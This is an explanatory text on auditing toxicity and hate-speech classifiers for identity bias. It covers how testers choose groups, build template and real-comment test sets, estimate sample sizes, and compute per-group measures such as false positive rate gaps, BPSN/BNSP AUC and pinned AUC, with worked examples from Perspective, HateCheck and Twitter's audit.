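### Equal test results, different biases

Two models with the same result on a held-out set can rely on a stereotype to very different degrees. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 100 language models that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. All 100 were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate at working out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to.

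The researchers then gave the models a stress test, which uses inputs designed to expose a particular weakness. Each sentence contained a profession and a pronoun, and the wording alone showed whom the pronoun meant. For each profession, the researchers measured how much changing the pronoun's gender altered a model's answer, and compared this with women's share of that profession in the United States. A model that ignored the stereotype would show no correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a model's accuracy was almost no help in predicting its correlation. In a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among models with nearly equal results.

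Baldini and colleagues found that toxicity classifiers can be about equally accurate but biased to very different degrees. They trained one model repeatedly on posts from Twitter and Gab, changing only the random seed. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic posts and on harmless ones, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. They also compared posts that mention religion with posts that don't, measuring the gap in the share of toxic posts caught and the gap in the false positive rate. The larger of the two gaps ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, depending on the seed.

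The variation was much smaller on Jigsaw's larger dataset, at most about 0.05. There the gap between groups generally kept shrinking as the researchers added training data, even after accuracy stopped improving. A team that watches only accuracy may therefore stop collecting data too early.

The random seed used in training can determine whether a comment near the threshold stays up. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity model 40 times with different seeds and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model. On 34% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 disagreed. That figure is high partly because it grows with the number of models compared (any two disagreed on only about 8% of texts) and partly because the datasets were deliberately difficult. Still, the versions sometimes disagreed on texts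 about which all the human raters had agreed, and they disagreed more often on texts targeting LGBTQ people (35%) than on texts targeting women or men (about 30%).

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of chance variation from a fault that helps every model fit the training data. The bias against "gay" probably involved both, since the skew in the comments favours the false rule and the seed affects how strongly each model follows it. A developer who retrains a model on the same data therefore cannot assume that an earlier bias test still applies.

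### Testers check the groups they think of

Somebody has to decide which groups to test. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products at 10 major companies and surveyed a wider group of 267 practitioners. One interviewee said that everybody on the team collected all the offensive results they could think of and tested for those, a process that misses any problem nobody on the team thinks of.

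Other interviewees described gaps in their teams' knowledge and testing. Customers had complained that an image-captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified those from others. One of its developers said the team could not simply add the missing photographs because nobody on it knew what all of these people looked like. A researcher working on a chatbot said that user studies had only 8 or 10 participants at a time, too few to represent everyone. The groups worth comparing also depend on the product. One technical director suggested that, for software that marks essays, comparing native speakers with other writers may be more useful than comparing the usual ethnic groups.

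In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was "very" or "extremely" accurate that their teams often discovered serious issues only after deployment, despite running user studies. One engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

These results probably overstate how often the public finds a problem first, because Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and deliberately approached teams whose products the press had criticised. Testing did work for the image-captioning developer they interviewed, who credited a carefully built test set with revealing that the system often mislabelled female doctors as nurses. Low priority was an obstacle as well as lack of imagination. When the survey asked respondents how much their team prioritised fairness, 36% answered "not at all".

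### What a few sentences would have caught

The test that Perspective needed would have taken little work. The ConceptNet post found a gap of 29 points with one sentence frame and two religions, and Jessamyn West found the bias by typing in ways people might describe themselves. Dixon's team later used frames such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything". Before the launch, Jigsaw could have tried 50 identity terms in ten such frames, which would have meant scoring 500 sentences with a tool built to score millions.

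Jigsaw missed the bias because of the tests it chose, and better tests could have revealed it before any user did. Researchers had described gender bias in word vectors in 2016, and David Auerbach needed only a day and the public text box to find strange scores. Still, the problem is easier to see in hindsight. Dixon and colleagues write that very little earlier work dealt with fairness in text classification, so Jigsaw had no standard procedure to follow. Rob Speer's public warning about classifiers of this kind came only in July 2017, five months after the launch.

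Those 500 sentences would also have missed other flaws. A list written before release cannot include slang that people invent afterwards. The comments in *WILDS* are limited in a similar way, because most were written within about a year and ideas of what is toxic online can change in months. Testers also need to know what a word means locally, since a friendly name for a group in one place can be an insult in another. A list of identity terms would not catch the high score for "I saw his ass yesterday", because the sentence names no group.

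Some faults lie outside the model. The TikTok classifier that Subasi and Chudziak studied reads only the first 64 word pieces of a clip's speech and on-screen text. Its software splits Vietnamese into more pieces than English, so it discards more of a Vietnamese clip's text. Template sentences are usually too short to reach such a limit.

A developer also cannot foresee how every site will use the scores. In Jigsaw's slides for a Data Council talk, a naively trained model gives "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82, a sentence about being transgender 0.52 and a definition of the word "Muslim" 0.46. A site that hides everything above 0.9 would show all three. A threshold of 0.8 would hide the first, and a threshold of 0.5 would hide the first two. A site that only sorts comments, with the lowest scores first, could place all three below comments that are no more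 polite. Jigsaw could have measured these scores before release, but only the site knows which comments it hides or ranks too low for readers to see.

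## Choosing groups and building test sets for them

Anyone who tests a classifier group by group has to decide which groups to test, what kind of text to use and how many examples to collect. The order matters because a group left off the list gets no test examples, and the kind of text determines how much each example costs to collect.

### Lists drawn up in advance

Dixon and colleagues hoped to replace their hand-compiled list of 51 identity terms with an automatic search, because their method can find bias only against terms on the list.

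Testers can start with the categories in discrimination law. HateCheck, a set of tests for hate speech classifiers that a team led by Paul Röttger released at the end of 2020, uses categories common in Western law, such as race, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Testers still have to pick groups within each category. HateCheck's seven groups are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Jewish people are not included, so HateCheck would not have caught the score of 72% that Perspective gave "Jews are human" in 2017.

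The right list also depends on the country. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) adapted the tests to ten more languages, with seven groups chosen for each. Women are on all ten lists, but lower-caste people are only on the Hindi one.

### Finding groups in the model's own errors

A team at Twitter looked for groups in the mistakes a model was already making. The model scored English tweets for "marginal abuse", which means content that does not break the rules but may still hurt people. Twitter used the scores to keep tweets out of the recommendations shown to people who did not follow the author, to rank replies, and to ask writers to reconsider before posting. It did not use them to delete tweets. A false positive could therefore reduce a writer's audience without the writer noticing.

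Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022), in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, started from tweets that annotators had already labelled, five annotators to a tweet. They applied the threshold that Twitter used for recommendations and compared the result with the labels, which separated the wrongly flagged tweets from the rest. Then they trained a second, much simpler model to predict from a tweet's words whether it was one of the wrongly flagged ones. This model gives each word a single weight, and a heavy weight means that the word points towards a false positive. The team left out very common and very rare words, which left 6,313, and read through the 350 with the heaviest weights. They sorted many of these into themes by hand:

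| Theme | Some of the words |
|---|---|
| Identity terms already on Jigsaw's list | gay, muslim, black, white, deaf |
| Other identity terms | islam, jew, woman, girl |
| Slurs that some groups have reclaimed | the N-word, slut, bitch |
| Possible counter-speech | racist, privileged |
| Countries and regions | palestine, ethiopia, russia, china |
| Politics | republican, feminist, trump, biden |
| Swear words used as grammar | ass, fuckin |

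Counter-speech answers or condemns abuse, often repeating its words. Few people writing a list of identity terms would think of "privileged" or "Ethiopia". Without any information about who wrote the tweets, the method also found "ass", the word that caused Perspective to give a high score to "I saw his ass yesterday".

A heavy weight can identify a word worth testing, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier wrongly flags tweets containing that word. The simple model compared wrongly flagged tweets with all the others, most of which were harmless, so a word common in flagged tweets of any kind could get a heavy weight even if most of the flags were right. In the team's later test data, annotators judged 671 of the 1,001 tweets containing "racist" to be abusive. The team therefore measured the errors for each word separately on newer tweets.

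The team also tried to repair the training data, which contained too few harmless tweets with these words because Twitter had deliberately sent its annotators many tweets with high scores. For each word, they added random tweets containing it, half as many as the harmless examples already there. This added about 46,000 tweets to the original 515,000. They left political and sexual words for later work.

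To judge the result, they estimated for each word how often an abusive tweet without the word scored higher than a harmless tweet with it. The gap between the best and worst words shrank from 0.317 to 0.264, while the model's overall AUC fell only from 0.963 to 0.961. But a measure of the spread across all the words barely changed, from 0.063 to 0.062, and the results for some words got worse. The team found no property of the data that explained which words improved, and they describe the gains in fairness as minimal.

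The method also has gaps. If annotators wrongly labelled a harmless tweet abusive, the model's flag counts as correct and the method misses the tweet's words. The cut-off for rare words removes small groups, and because most people who tweeted in English lived in the United States or Britain, the list is skewed towards their concerns.

Still, a developer can run the method on any large set of labelled texts, without a released product or a complaint. In the 31,866 Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used to test their classifier, "gay" would have been common enough to pass Twitter's cut-off, so the method might have flagged the word even if nobody had suspected it.

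### Template sentences

Once a tester has a list, the cheapest texts are template sentences. Dixon and colleagues used frames like these:

| Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|
| I am [term] | I hate all [term] |
| I am a [term] person, ask me anything | I am a [term] person and I hate your guts |
| [term] people are just like everyone else | [term] people are gross and universally terrible |

Half of their 77,000 sentences are toxic, and each term appears in about 1,500. Without the toxic sentences, a model that gave everything a low score would pass the test. The toxic sentences also show whether a model misses abuse of some groups more often than abuse of others.

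Templates are good at exposing large errors that depend on a single word, and they need almost no labelling, since the frame determines the label. They miss most of what makes real comments difficult, such as sarcasm, quotation and long arguments. A model that fails on one version of a frame will also often fail on the others, so 1,500 sentences from a limited number of frames contain less information than 1,500 separate comments.

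### Swapping names in real comments

A tester can also take real comments and change only the person they mention. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) picked 1,000 comments from each of four sources: Reddit, the forums of the fitness site Fitocracy, Facebook comments on politicians' posts, and Facebook comments on other public figures' posts. Each comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she". They replaced the pronoun with each name in a list of controversial celebrities and politicians, and scored every version with a toxicity model.

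On average, a comment's scores with the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring names differed by 0.10 to 0.12. Among the researchers' made-up examples, "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. The average range exaggerates the usual effect, because it compares the two most extreme names and grows with the length of the list. The standard deviation between names was only about 0.02. But a small shift can still move a comment across a threshold. The researchers estimate that replacing the pronoun with a name could change the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic, depending on the threshold.

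This test needs no labels, because it compares scores for the same comment with different names. A site can therefore run it on its own comments, including their slang. However, the test does not show which of two scores is right. It also assumes that changing the name should not change the score, which is sometimes false. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should not get the same score. Swapping identity terms can cause the same problem, for example if "Muslims" replaces "Christians" in a comment about Easter.

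The study used famous people, so it measured bias for or against individuals. To measure bias for or against groups, a tester would choose names common in each group, as ConceptNet did with "Emily" and "Shaniqua". The researchers suggest doing this for nationality, caste and religion.

### Functional tests

Templates and name swaps check whether a word changes the score, while functional tests check whether a classifier can handle a particular use of language. HateCheck has 29 functional tests, with 3,728 cases. Its makers chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 NGO workers who dealt with online hate.

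Eighteen of the tests contain different kinds of hate speech, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble it. Some negate a hateful statement, as in "I don't hate Black people". Others quote abuse to condemn it, or use a slur that the targeted group has reclaimed. A classifier that mostly reacts to words will get these wrong, because they use the same words as the abuse.

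HateCheck's makers used it to test four classifiers, two of them commercial, and found serious weaknesses. According to the summary in *Lost in Moderation* (2025), the classifiers were biased in how they treated groups including women, disabled people and immigrants, and had trouble with counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

A model can do much better if it is trained on the right examples. For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), people wrote texts meant to fool a classifier, and the researchers retrained it on those texts over several rounds. The last version correctly classified 95% of HateCheck's hateful cases and 93% of its harmless ones. An earlier version had reached 91% on the hateful cases but only 67% on the harmless ones, a gap that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. The researchers warn that their training texts targeted the same weaknesses as HateCheck's cases, so the test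 may not have been independent. HateCheck has also been public for years, so a newer model's training data may include its cases.

Language models can be tested without such training, using only a prompt, but the result then depends partly on the prompt. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, gave three small language models differently worded definitions of hate speech. A more detailed definition sometimes reduced the number of missed hateful texts and sometimes mainly reduced false positives, and the effect varied across models and datasets. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, but one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, was wrong about 27 of the 173 cases of quoting counter-speech (16%).

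Wang and Song also found that HateCheck's results by group can mislead because the groups do not all get the same sentences. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and these accounted for 8 of the model's 13 false positives on sentences about Black people. Wang and Song then compared only the 96 harmless templates that are identical for all seven groups. The error rate was still higher for sentences about Black people, but the gap was now 3.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.2 to 7.8). The errors on reclaimed slurs still hurt people, but they do not show that the model treats the same sentence differently when it is about Black people.

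The same templates confirmed a bias in the other direction. Two of the four models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of them, Hy4 Preview, classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence as hateful when it was about trans people. The classifiers of 2021 also made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

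Testers need to make some adjustments to HateCheck before using it on a toxicity classifier, because its definition of hate is narrower than toxicity. "You are human garbage" is labeled non-hateful because it does not attack anyone for belonging to a protected group, but it is certainly toxic. All four of Wang and Song's models got the same 26 cases wrong, and 24 of these were abuse of this kind. Testers should relabel such cases or leave them out.

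### Other languages

Native speakers adapted the English cases for the multilingual version, which Jigsaw commissioned, rather than simply translating them. Grammar alone made this necessary. A single slot for "Jew" does not work in German, for example, because a template needs "der Jude" in one place and "den Juden" in another. The multilingual set has 36,582 cases in ten languages. The team left out reclaimed slurs because most of the ten languages have no direct equivalents of the English cases. A model can therefore do well on this set without having been tested on reclaimed slurs.

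Röttger and colleagues tried the set on a model that they had trained on tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. It did well on held-out tweets, but these are the shares of cases that it classified correctly:

| Type of case | Italian | Hindi | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate that dehumanises a group | 95.0% | 82.9% | 92.9% |
| Positive statements that name a group | 81.4% | 40.0% | 47.6% |
| Harmless negations of a hateful statement | 33.6% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
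| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 37.9% | 17.1% | 10.3% |

The model's training data for this task contained no Hindi or Arabic, and in those languages the model wrongly flagged more than half of the positive statements about groups. The test cases differ somewhat between languages, so small differences between columns mean little, but the differences for Hindi and Arabic are large.

Its bias also changed with the language. On a measure that combines both kinds of error, where 100 is perfect, the model scored 70.9 for French cases about women and 56.4 for the same cases about gay people. In Italian it scored 70.1 and 68.2, so a test in Italian would have missed the problem in French. Many people also mix languages within a sentence. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a test set for Hindi, added six tests for this, and every model tested did very poorly on them.

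### Real comments with identity labels

Testers made up all the sentences in HateCheck and all of Dixon's. To test on real comments, someone has to find out which groups each comment mentions. Searching for identity terms is quick but misses many comments, such as those that say "same-sex marriage" without using any of the usual words for gay people, or "people who do not believe in any god" instead of "atheists".

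Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, had people read the comments instead. Their set has 1.8 million comments from the Civil Comments platform, the source of the data in *WILDS*. Raters judged every comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". For 450,000 comments, they also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list. Similar lists covered sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability, and most of them had an option for "other".

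Few comments mention any particular small group, so the team used models trained on earlier rounds of labels to preselect some comments that were likely to mention one. This saves a great deal of reading, but the set probably contains too few of the indirect mentions that the models could not recognise.

Borkan's team compared two versions of Perspective's toxicity model on real comments and on template sentences. The real comments revealed more bias than the templates did, though the groups that fared worst were largely the same. The templates were especially misleading about bias against Black people. The newer version ranked almost all the toxic template sentences above the harmless ones containing "black", though those harmless sentences still scored higher than harmless sentences with other terms. In real comments, the bias towards toxicity was among the strongest for comments mentioning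 Black people.

Real comments also make it harder to find the cause of a model's errors. Comments about one group may be longer, angrier or more political than comments about another, and the raters may have been biased. If a model does badly on real comments about a group, templates can help check whether the group's name alone raises the score.

### Texts by a group and texts about it

The identity labels record which groups a comment mentions, not who wrote it. A deaf person writing about football, for example, usually mentions no group. This limitation doesn't matter if the bias comes from identity terms, but a test set of texts about Black people cannot show how a model treats African American English. Testers need texts *by* the group for that, from authors who have stated their identity or from speakers who can confirm that a text sounds natural. Guessing authors' identity from their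 posts raises problems of privacy and stereotyping, which was one reason the Twitter team worked with keywords.

Reclaimed slurs belong in both kinds of test because the same sentence can be friendly from one writer and abusive from another. The tests should include real examples of reclaimed use. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), WildGuard, a language model trained to detect harmful text, flagged every reclaimed use of three slurs. People in the group should label these examples, though they may disagree. Yee and colleagues point out that some members accept a reclaimed slur, some do not, and some accept it only from other members.

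### How many examples

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model wrongly flags harmless comments containing "gay". If the true false positive rate is about 20%, and the estimate should be within 3 percentage points of it in 95 out of 100 samples, the usual formula gives the number of harmless comments:

1.96² × 0.20 × (1 − 0.20) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 683

The 1.96 corresponds to the 95% confidence level, and the 0.03 is the margin of error. Because the margin is squared, halving it requires four times as many comments. A margin of 5 points takes 246 comments, and a margin of 1 point takes more than 6,000.

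Finding 683 such comments by chance takes a very large sample. On Wikipedia's talk pages, 0.5% of comments contain "gay". About 0.29% of all comments (0.03 × 0.096) contain the word and are toxic, which leaves 0.21% that contain it and are harmless. The tester would need roughly 320,000 random comments (683 ÷ 0.0021), about two and a half times as many as Dixon's team had for training. Because the published percentages are rounded, the real number could be anywhere from about 220,000 to 600,000. For "bisexual", the tester would need between two and three million.

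Searching for the word first requires far less labeling. About 42% of the comments containing "gay" are harmless, so raters would have to label only about 1,600 of them to find 683 harmless ones. But the search must not depend on the model's scores. A tester who collects comments that the model scored highly will find too many false positives, because the comments were chosen for their high scores.

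Twitter's audit shows how quickly the numbers run out, even for a company with access to every tweet. The table gives the harmless tweets in its test data for six of the keywords, and the margin of error that a random sample of that size would have if the false positive rate were 20%:

| Keyword | Harmless tweets | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| women | 3,428 | ±1.3 points |
| gay | 1,119 | ±2.3 points |
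| transgender | 520 | ±3.4 points |
| muslim | 307 | ±4.5 points |
| lesbian | 141 | ±6.6 points |
| privileged | 55 | ±10.6 points |

Only 13 of the 33 keywords reached 683. Twitter's sample was also not random, since some tweets were included because of their high scores. The Civil Comments set covers some small groups better, with 2,499 comments that mention transgender people, almost 2,000 of them harmless.

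Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring one, because both estimates have sampling error. With 683 harmless comments per group and rates of around 20%, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.2 points, so a measured gap of 3 points could easily be chance.

### Combined identities

The sentence that made Perspective notorious, "I am a gay black woman", mentions three groups. Real comments that do this are very rare. If "gay" and "black" occurred independently on Wikipedia's talk pages, only about four of the 127,820 training comments would contain both. The actual number is probably higher, but it is far below 683. The Twitter team warns that people who belong to several marginalised groups can suffer the worst harm, and that a method like theirs, which finds the most common problems, may miss that harm.

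Templates are the practical way to look for such cases. Fifty terms make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Putting each pair into ten sentence frames produces 12,250 sentences, which a classifier can score quickly, although someone has to remove combinations that make no sense. A tester can then spend the labelling budget on real comments about the few combinations whose scores differ markedly from those of their separate terms.

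## Calculating and reading error measures for each group

Once a tester has labelled comments for each group and the classifier's score for every comment, the rest is arithmetic. There are several ways to do it, and they can give opposite answers about the same model. A made-up test set of 14 comments is small enough to check by hand. Six of the comments mention a particular group (the subgroup) and eight do not (the background):

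| | Scores of toxic comments | Scores of harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Subgroup | 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 | 0.75, 0.65, 0.5 |

The bias is easy to see here because every harmless comment about the subgroup scores at least 0.5, while harmless background comments score at most 0.3.

### Error rates at a threshold

The simplest measures are the two error rates at one threshold: the share of harmless comments flagged (the false positive rate, or FPR) and the share of toxic comments missed (the false negative rate, or FNR). The tester calculates each rate separately for the subgroup and the background, then subtracts:

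false positive rate gap = FPR of the subgroup − FPR of the background

A false positive rate gap above zero means the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about the group more often than other harmless comments. A false negative rate gap above zero means it misses more of the abuse that mentions the group than of other abuse.

At a threshold of 0.6, the classifier flags every comment that scores above 0.6. That includes none of the 4 harmless background comments but 2 of the 3 harmless subgroup comments, so the false positive rate gap is 67 percentage points. Other thresholds give different results:

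| Threshold | Harmless flagged, background | Harmless flagged, subgroup | Toxic missed, background | Toxic missed, subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.6 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.8 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate gap is zero, but the scores are as biased as before. The classifier now catches all the toxic comments about the subgroup but only a quarter of the other toxic comments. A tester who checked only the false positive rate at this threshold would miss the bias.

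Error rates can also be wrong because they were divided by the wrong total. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, trained several models on the Civil Comments data and reported that both error rates were two to three times as high for comments that mention an identity. For one network, the false negative rates were 8% for these comments and 3% for the rest, which is hard to reconcile with its AUC of 0.76. When a model answers only yes or no, its AUC is one minus the average of its false positive and false negative rates, so those two rates should add up to about 48%.

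The researchers probably divided the missed toxic comments by all comments. In their data, 14.9% of the comments that mention an identity were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. Dividing by only the toxic comments gives false negative rates of about 54% and 44%, a much smaller difference. The difference in false positive rates remains because most comments of both kinds are harmless, so dividing by all comments instead of only the harmless ones changes those rates less.

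Dixon and colleagues reduced the rates for many identity terms to one number by adding up each term's distance from the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = sum over all terms *t* of |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

Adding harmless passages to the training data reduced this total by 29%. The total works for comparing two models on the same list of terms, but it grows with the length of the list and doesn't distinguish terms the classifier flags too often from terms it flags too rarely.

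### Measures that need no threshold

AUC is the share of all pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment in which the toxic comment scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The example has 7 × 7 = 49 pairs, and the toxic comment scores higher in 46 of them, so the overall AUC is 46/49, or 0.94. In the other three pairs, a toxic background comment scores lower than a harmless comment about the subgroup.

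Borkan and colleagues defined three measures that each use only some of the pairs. In the measures' names, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless, so BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative".

| Measure | Probability that... | In the example | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | a toxic subgroup comment outscores a harmless subgroup comment | 9/9 = 1.0 | The model confuses abuse and harmless talk within the group |
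| BPSN AUC | a toxic background comment outscores a harmless subgroup comment | 9/12 = 0.75 | Harmless comments about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC | a toxic subgroup comment outscores a harmless background comment | 12/12 = 1.0 | Toxic comments about the group score too low, so false negatives are likely |

Subgroup AUC is perfect here because it compares the subgroup's comments only with one another, and adding 0.3 to all their scores would not change their order. Dixon and colleagues illustrated the problem with simulated comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". The model gave much higher scores to comments with "short", but AUC was 0.93 within each set and fell to 0.79 only when they combined the three sets.

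The same thing happens with real data. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) trained a model to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. Its AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, so it looked slightly more accurate for Black defendants. But it correctly ranked only 60.4% of pairs made up of a Black defendant who did not reoffend and a white defendant who reoffended violently. With the races reversed, it correctly ranked 81.3%. Their measure, xAUC, compares two groups directly, so it would suit a tester who wants to compare comments about Muslims with comments about Christians.

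BPSN and BNSP AUC fall only when a toxic comment scores below a harmless one. To detect smaller shifts, Borkan and colleagues added two average equality gaps (AEGs), which compare toxic comments with toxic ones and harmless with harmless:

positive AEG = ½ − probability that a toxic background comment outscores a toxic subgroup comment

negative AEG = ½ − probability that a harmless background comment outscores a harmless subgroup comment

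Here too, "positive" refers to toxic comments and "negative" to harmless ones. Both gaps run from −0.5 to 0.5, and a value above zero means the subgroup's comments tend to score higher. (The paper also defines the gaps with the opposite sign, but its results follow this definition.) In the example, every harmless subgroup comment scores higher than every harmless background comment, so the negative AEG is 0.5, the maximum. Among the 12 pairs of toxic comments, the background comment scores higher in one and ties in another. The tie counts as half, so the positive AEG is 0.5 − 1.5/12 = 0.375.

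The team simulated several faults to see how the five measures respond:

| Simulated fault | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup scores slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Subgroup scores far too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Subgroup scores far too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Toxic and harmless subgroup comments hard to tell apart | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
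| Subgroup scores more spread out | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The last fault hardly affects any of the five, although it could still produce unequal error rates at some thresholds.

An improvement in one measure can hide a loss in another. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, trained one model on an ordinary mix of comments and another almost entirely on comments that mention no identity. The models' overall AUCs were 0.970 and 0.973. For comments about gay people, the second model had a higher BPSN AUC (0.944 against 0.87) but a lower BNSP AUC (0.927 against 0.973) and a lower subgroup AUC. The second model would probably flag fewer harmless comments about gay people but miss more abusive ones.

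When there are many groups, some testers combine the results into one figure per measure. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) does this for language models with a power mean, which can give extra weight to the worst groups. Suppose nine groups have a BPSN AUC of 1.0 and one has 0.43. The ordinary average is 0.94, but a power mean with an exponent of −5 is 0.66. The tester still needs the separate results to see which group has the problem.

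### Perspective's first and sixth versions

Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained on extra data to reduce the bias. On template sentences, the results included:

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Subgroup AUC, version 1 | Negative AEG, version 1 | Negative AEG, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
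| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

A BPSN AUC of 0.43 is worse than guessing. In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher, more often than not, than a toxic sentence without the word. Subgroup AUC was 0.98 all along, so a team that measured only performance within each group would have seen almost no fault.

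The sixth version corrected most of the misordering, but the negative AEG barely changed for "gay" and grew for "bisexual". For "gay" it was 0.47, which means that a harmless sentence without the word outscored a harmless sentence with it only about 3% of the time. Most harmless sentences with "gay" now scored below the toxic ones but still near the top of the harmless ones, where a site with a low threshold could flag them.

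On real comments shorter than 100 characters, the sixth version did better for most groups. Results changed much less across comments of all lengths. This fits Jigsaw's correction, since the data it added was mostly short texts. The measures did not improve for Black and Asian people, for whom the team had added no harmless examples. The versions may have differed in other ways, but this pattern makes the added data the most likely cause of the gains.

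The real comments also revealed a fault that the templates had missed. The first version's scores for harmless short comments about gay people overlapped almost completely with its scores for toxic ones. The model could easily separate "I am gay" from "I hate all gay people", but it was bad at telling harmless and toxic real comments apart, even within this one group.

### Why the team gave up pinned AUC

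Dixon and colleagues had earlier proposed a single measure for each group, pinned AUC. They mixed a sample of comments about the group with an equally large sample of all comments, then calculated AUC on the mixture. Unlike subgroup AUC, pinned AUC falls when a group's scores are too high overall. In the simulation, it was 0.84 for "tall" and "average" and 0.79 for "short".

*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) explains why the team changed its mind about pinned AUC. Pinned AUC is a weighted average of the background AUC, subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC. Each is weighted by its share of the toxic–harmless pairs in the mixture, so the result depends on how many of the group's comments are toxic.

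In the worked example, half the comments in each group are toxic. If the two groups make up equal halves of the mixture, all four AUCs have the same weight:

pinned AUC = (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.75 + 1.0) ÷ 4 = 0.94

Now suppose that 90% of the subgroup's comments are toxic, and that the scores of toxic and harmless comments are spread as before. Fewer harmless subgroup comments are available to compare, so the weight of BPSN AUC drops from 25% to about 6%, and pinned AUC rises to 0.985. The model looks less biased because people attack the group more often, even though it scores harmless comments about the group as badly as before.

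The team demonstrated this on the first version of Perspective. They randomly removed half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay", and pinned AUC for the word rose from 0.87 to 0.91 even though the model hadn't changed. Dixon's original templates avoided the problem because each term had equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences, but real comments rarely divide so evenly. BPSN AUC doesn't depend on this balance, because it only compares toxic comments that don't mention the group with harmless comments that do.

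### Which threshold to test

The tester should calculate error rates at the threshold the site acts on. Coral's default was 0.8, according to the *Toxic Comments* page of the Coral Project's documentation. If a comment still scored above 0.8 after the writer had seen a warning, Coral held it for a moderator. A tester who uses 0.5 learns little about the errors on such a site. A developer whose customers choose their own thresholds can publish the rates for several, as in the table for the 14 comments.

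Dixon's team used the threshold at which a model's overall false positive and false negative rates are equal. This gives a common rule for comparing models even when one tends to give higher scores than another, but a site has no particular reason to choose that threshold.

AUC measures cannot replace this step. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, proved that equal AUCs of this kind guarantee only that two groups' error rates match at some threshold, which may not be one anybody wants to use. In their made-up example, a bank that sets its credit-score threshold at 0.72 turns away 20% of the creditworthy applicants in each group, but at 0.85 it turns away 30% in one group and 60% in the other.

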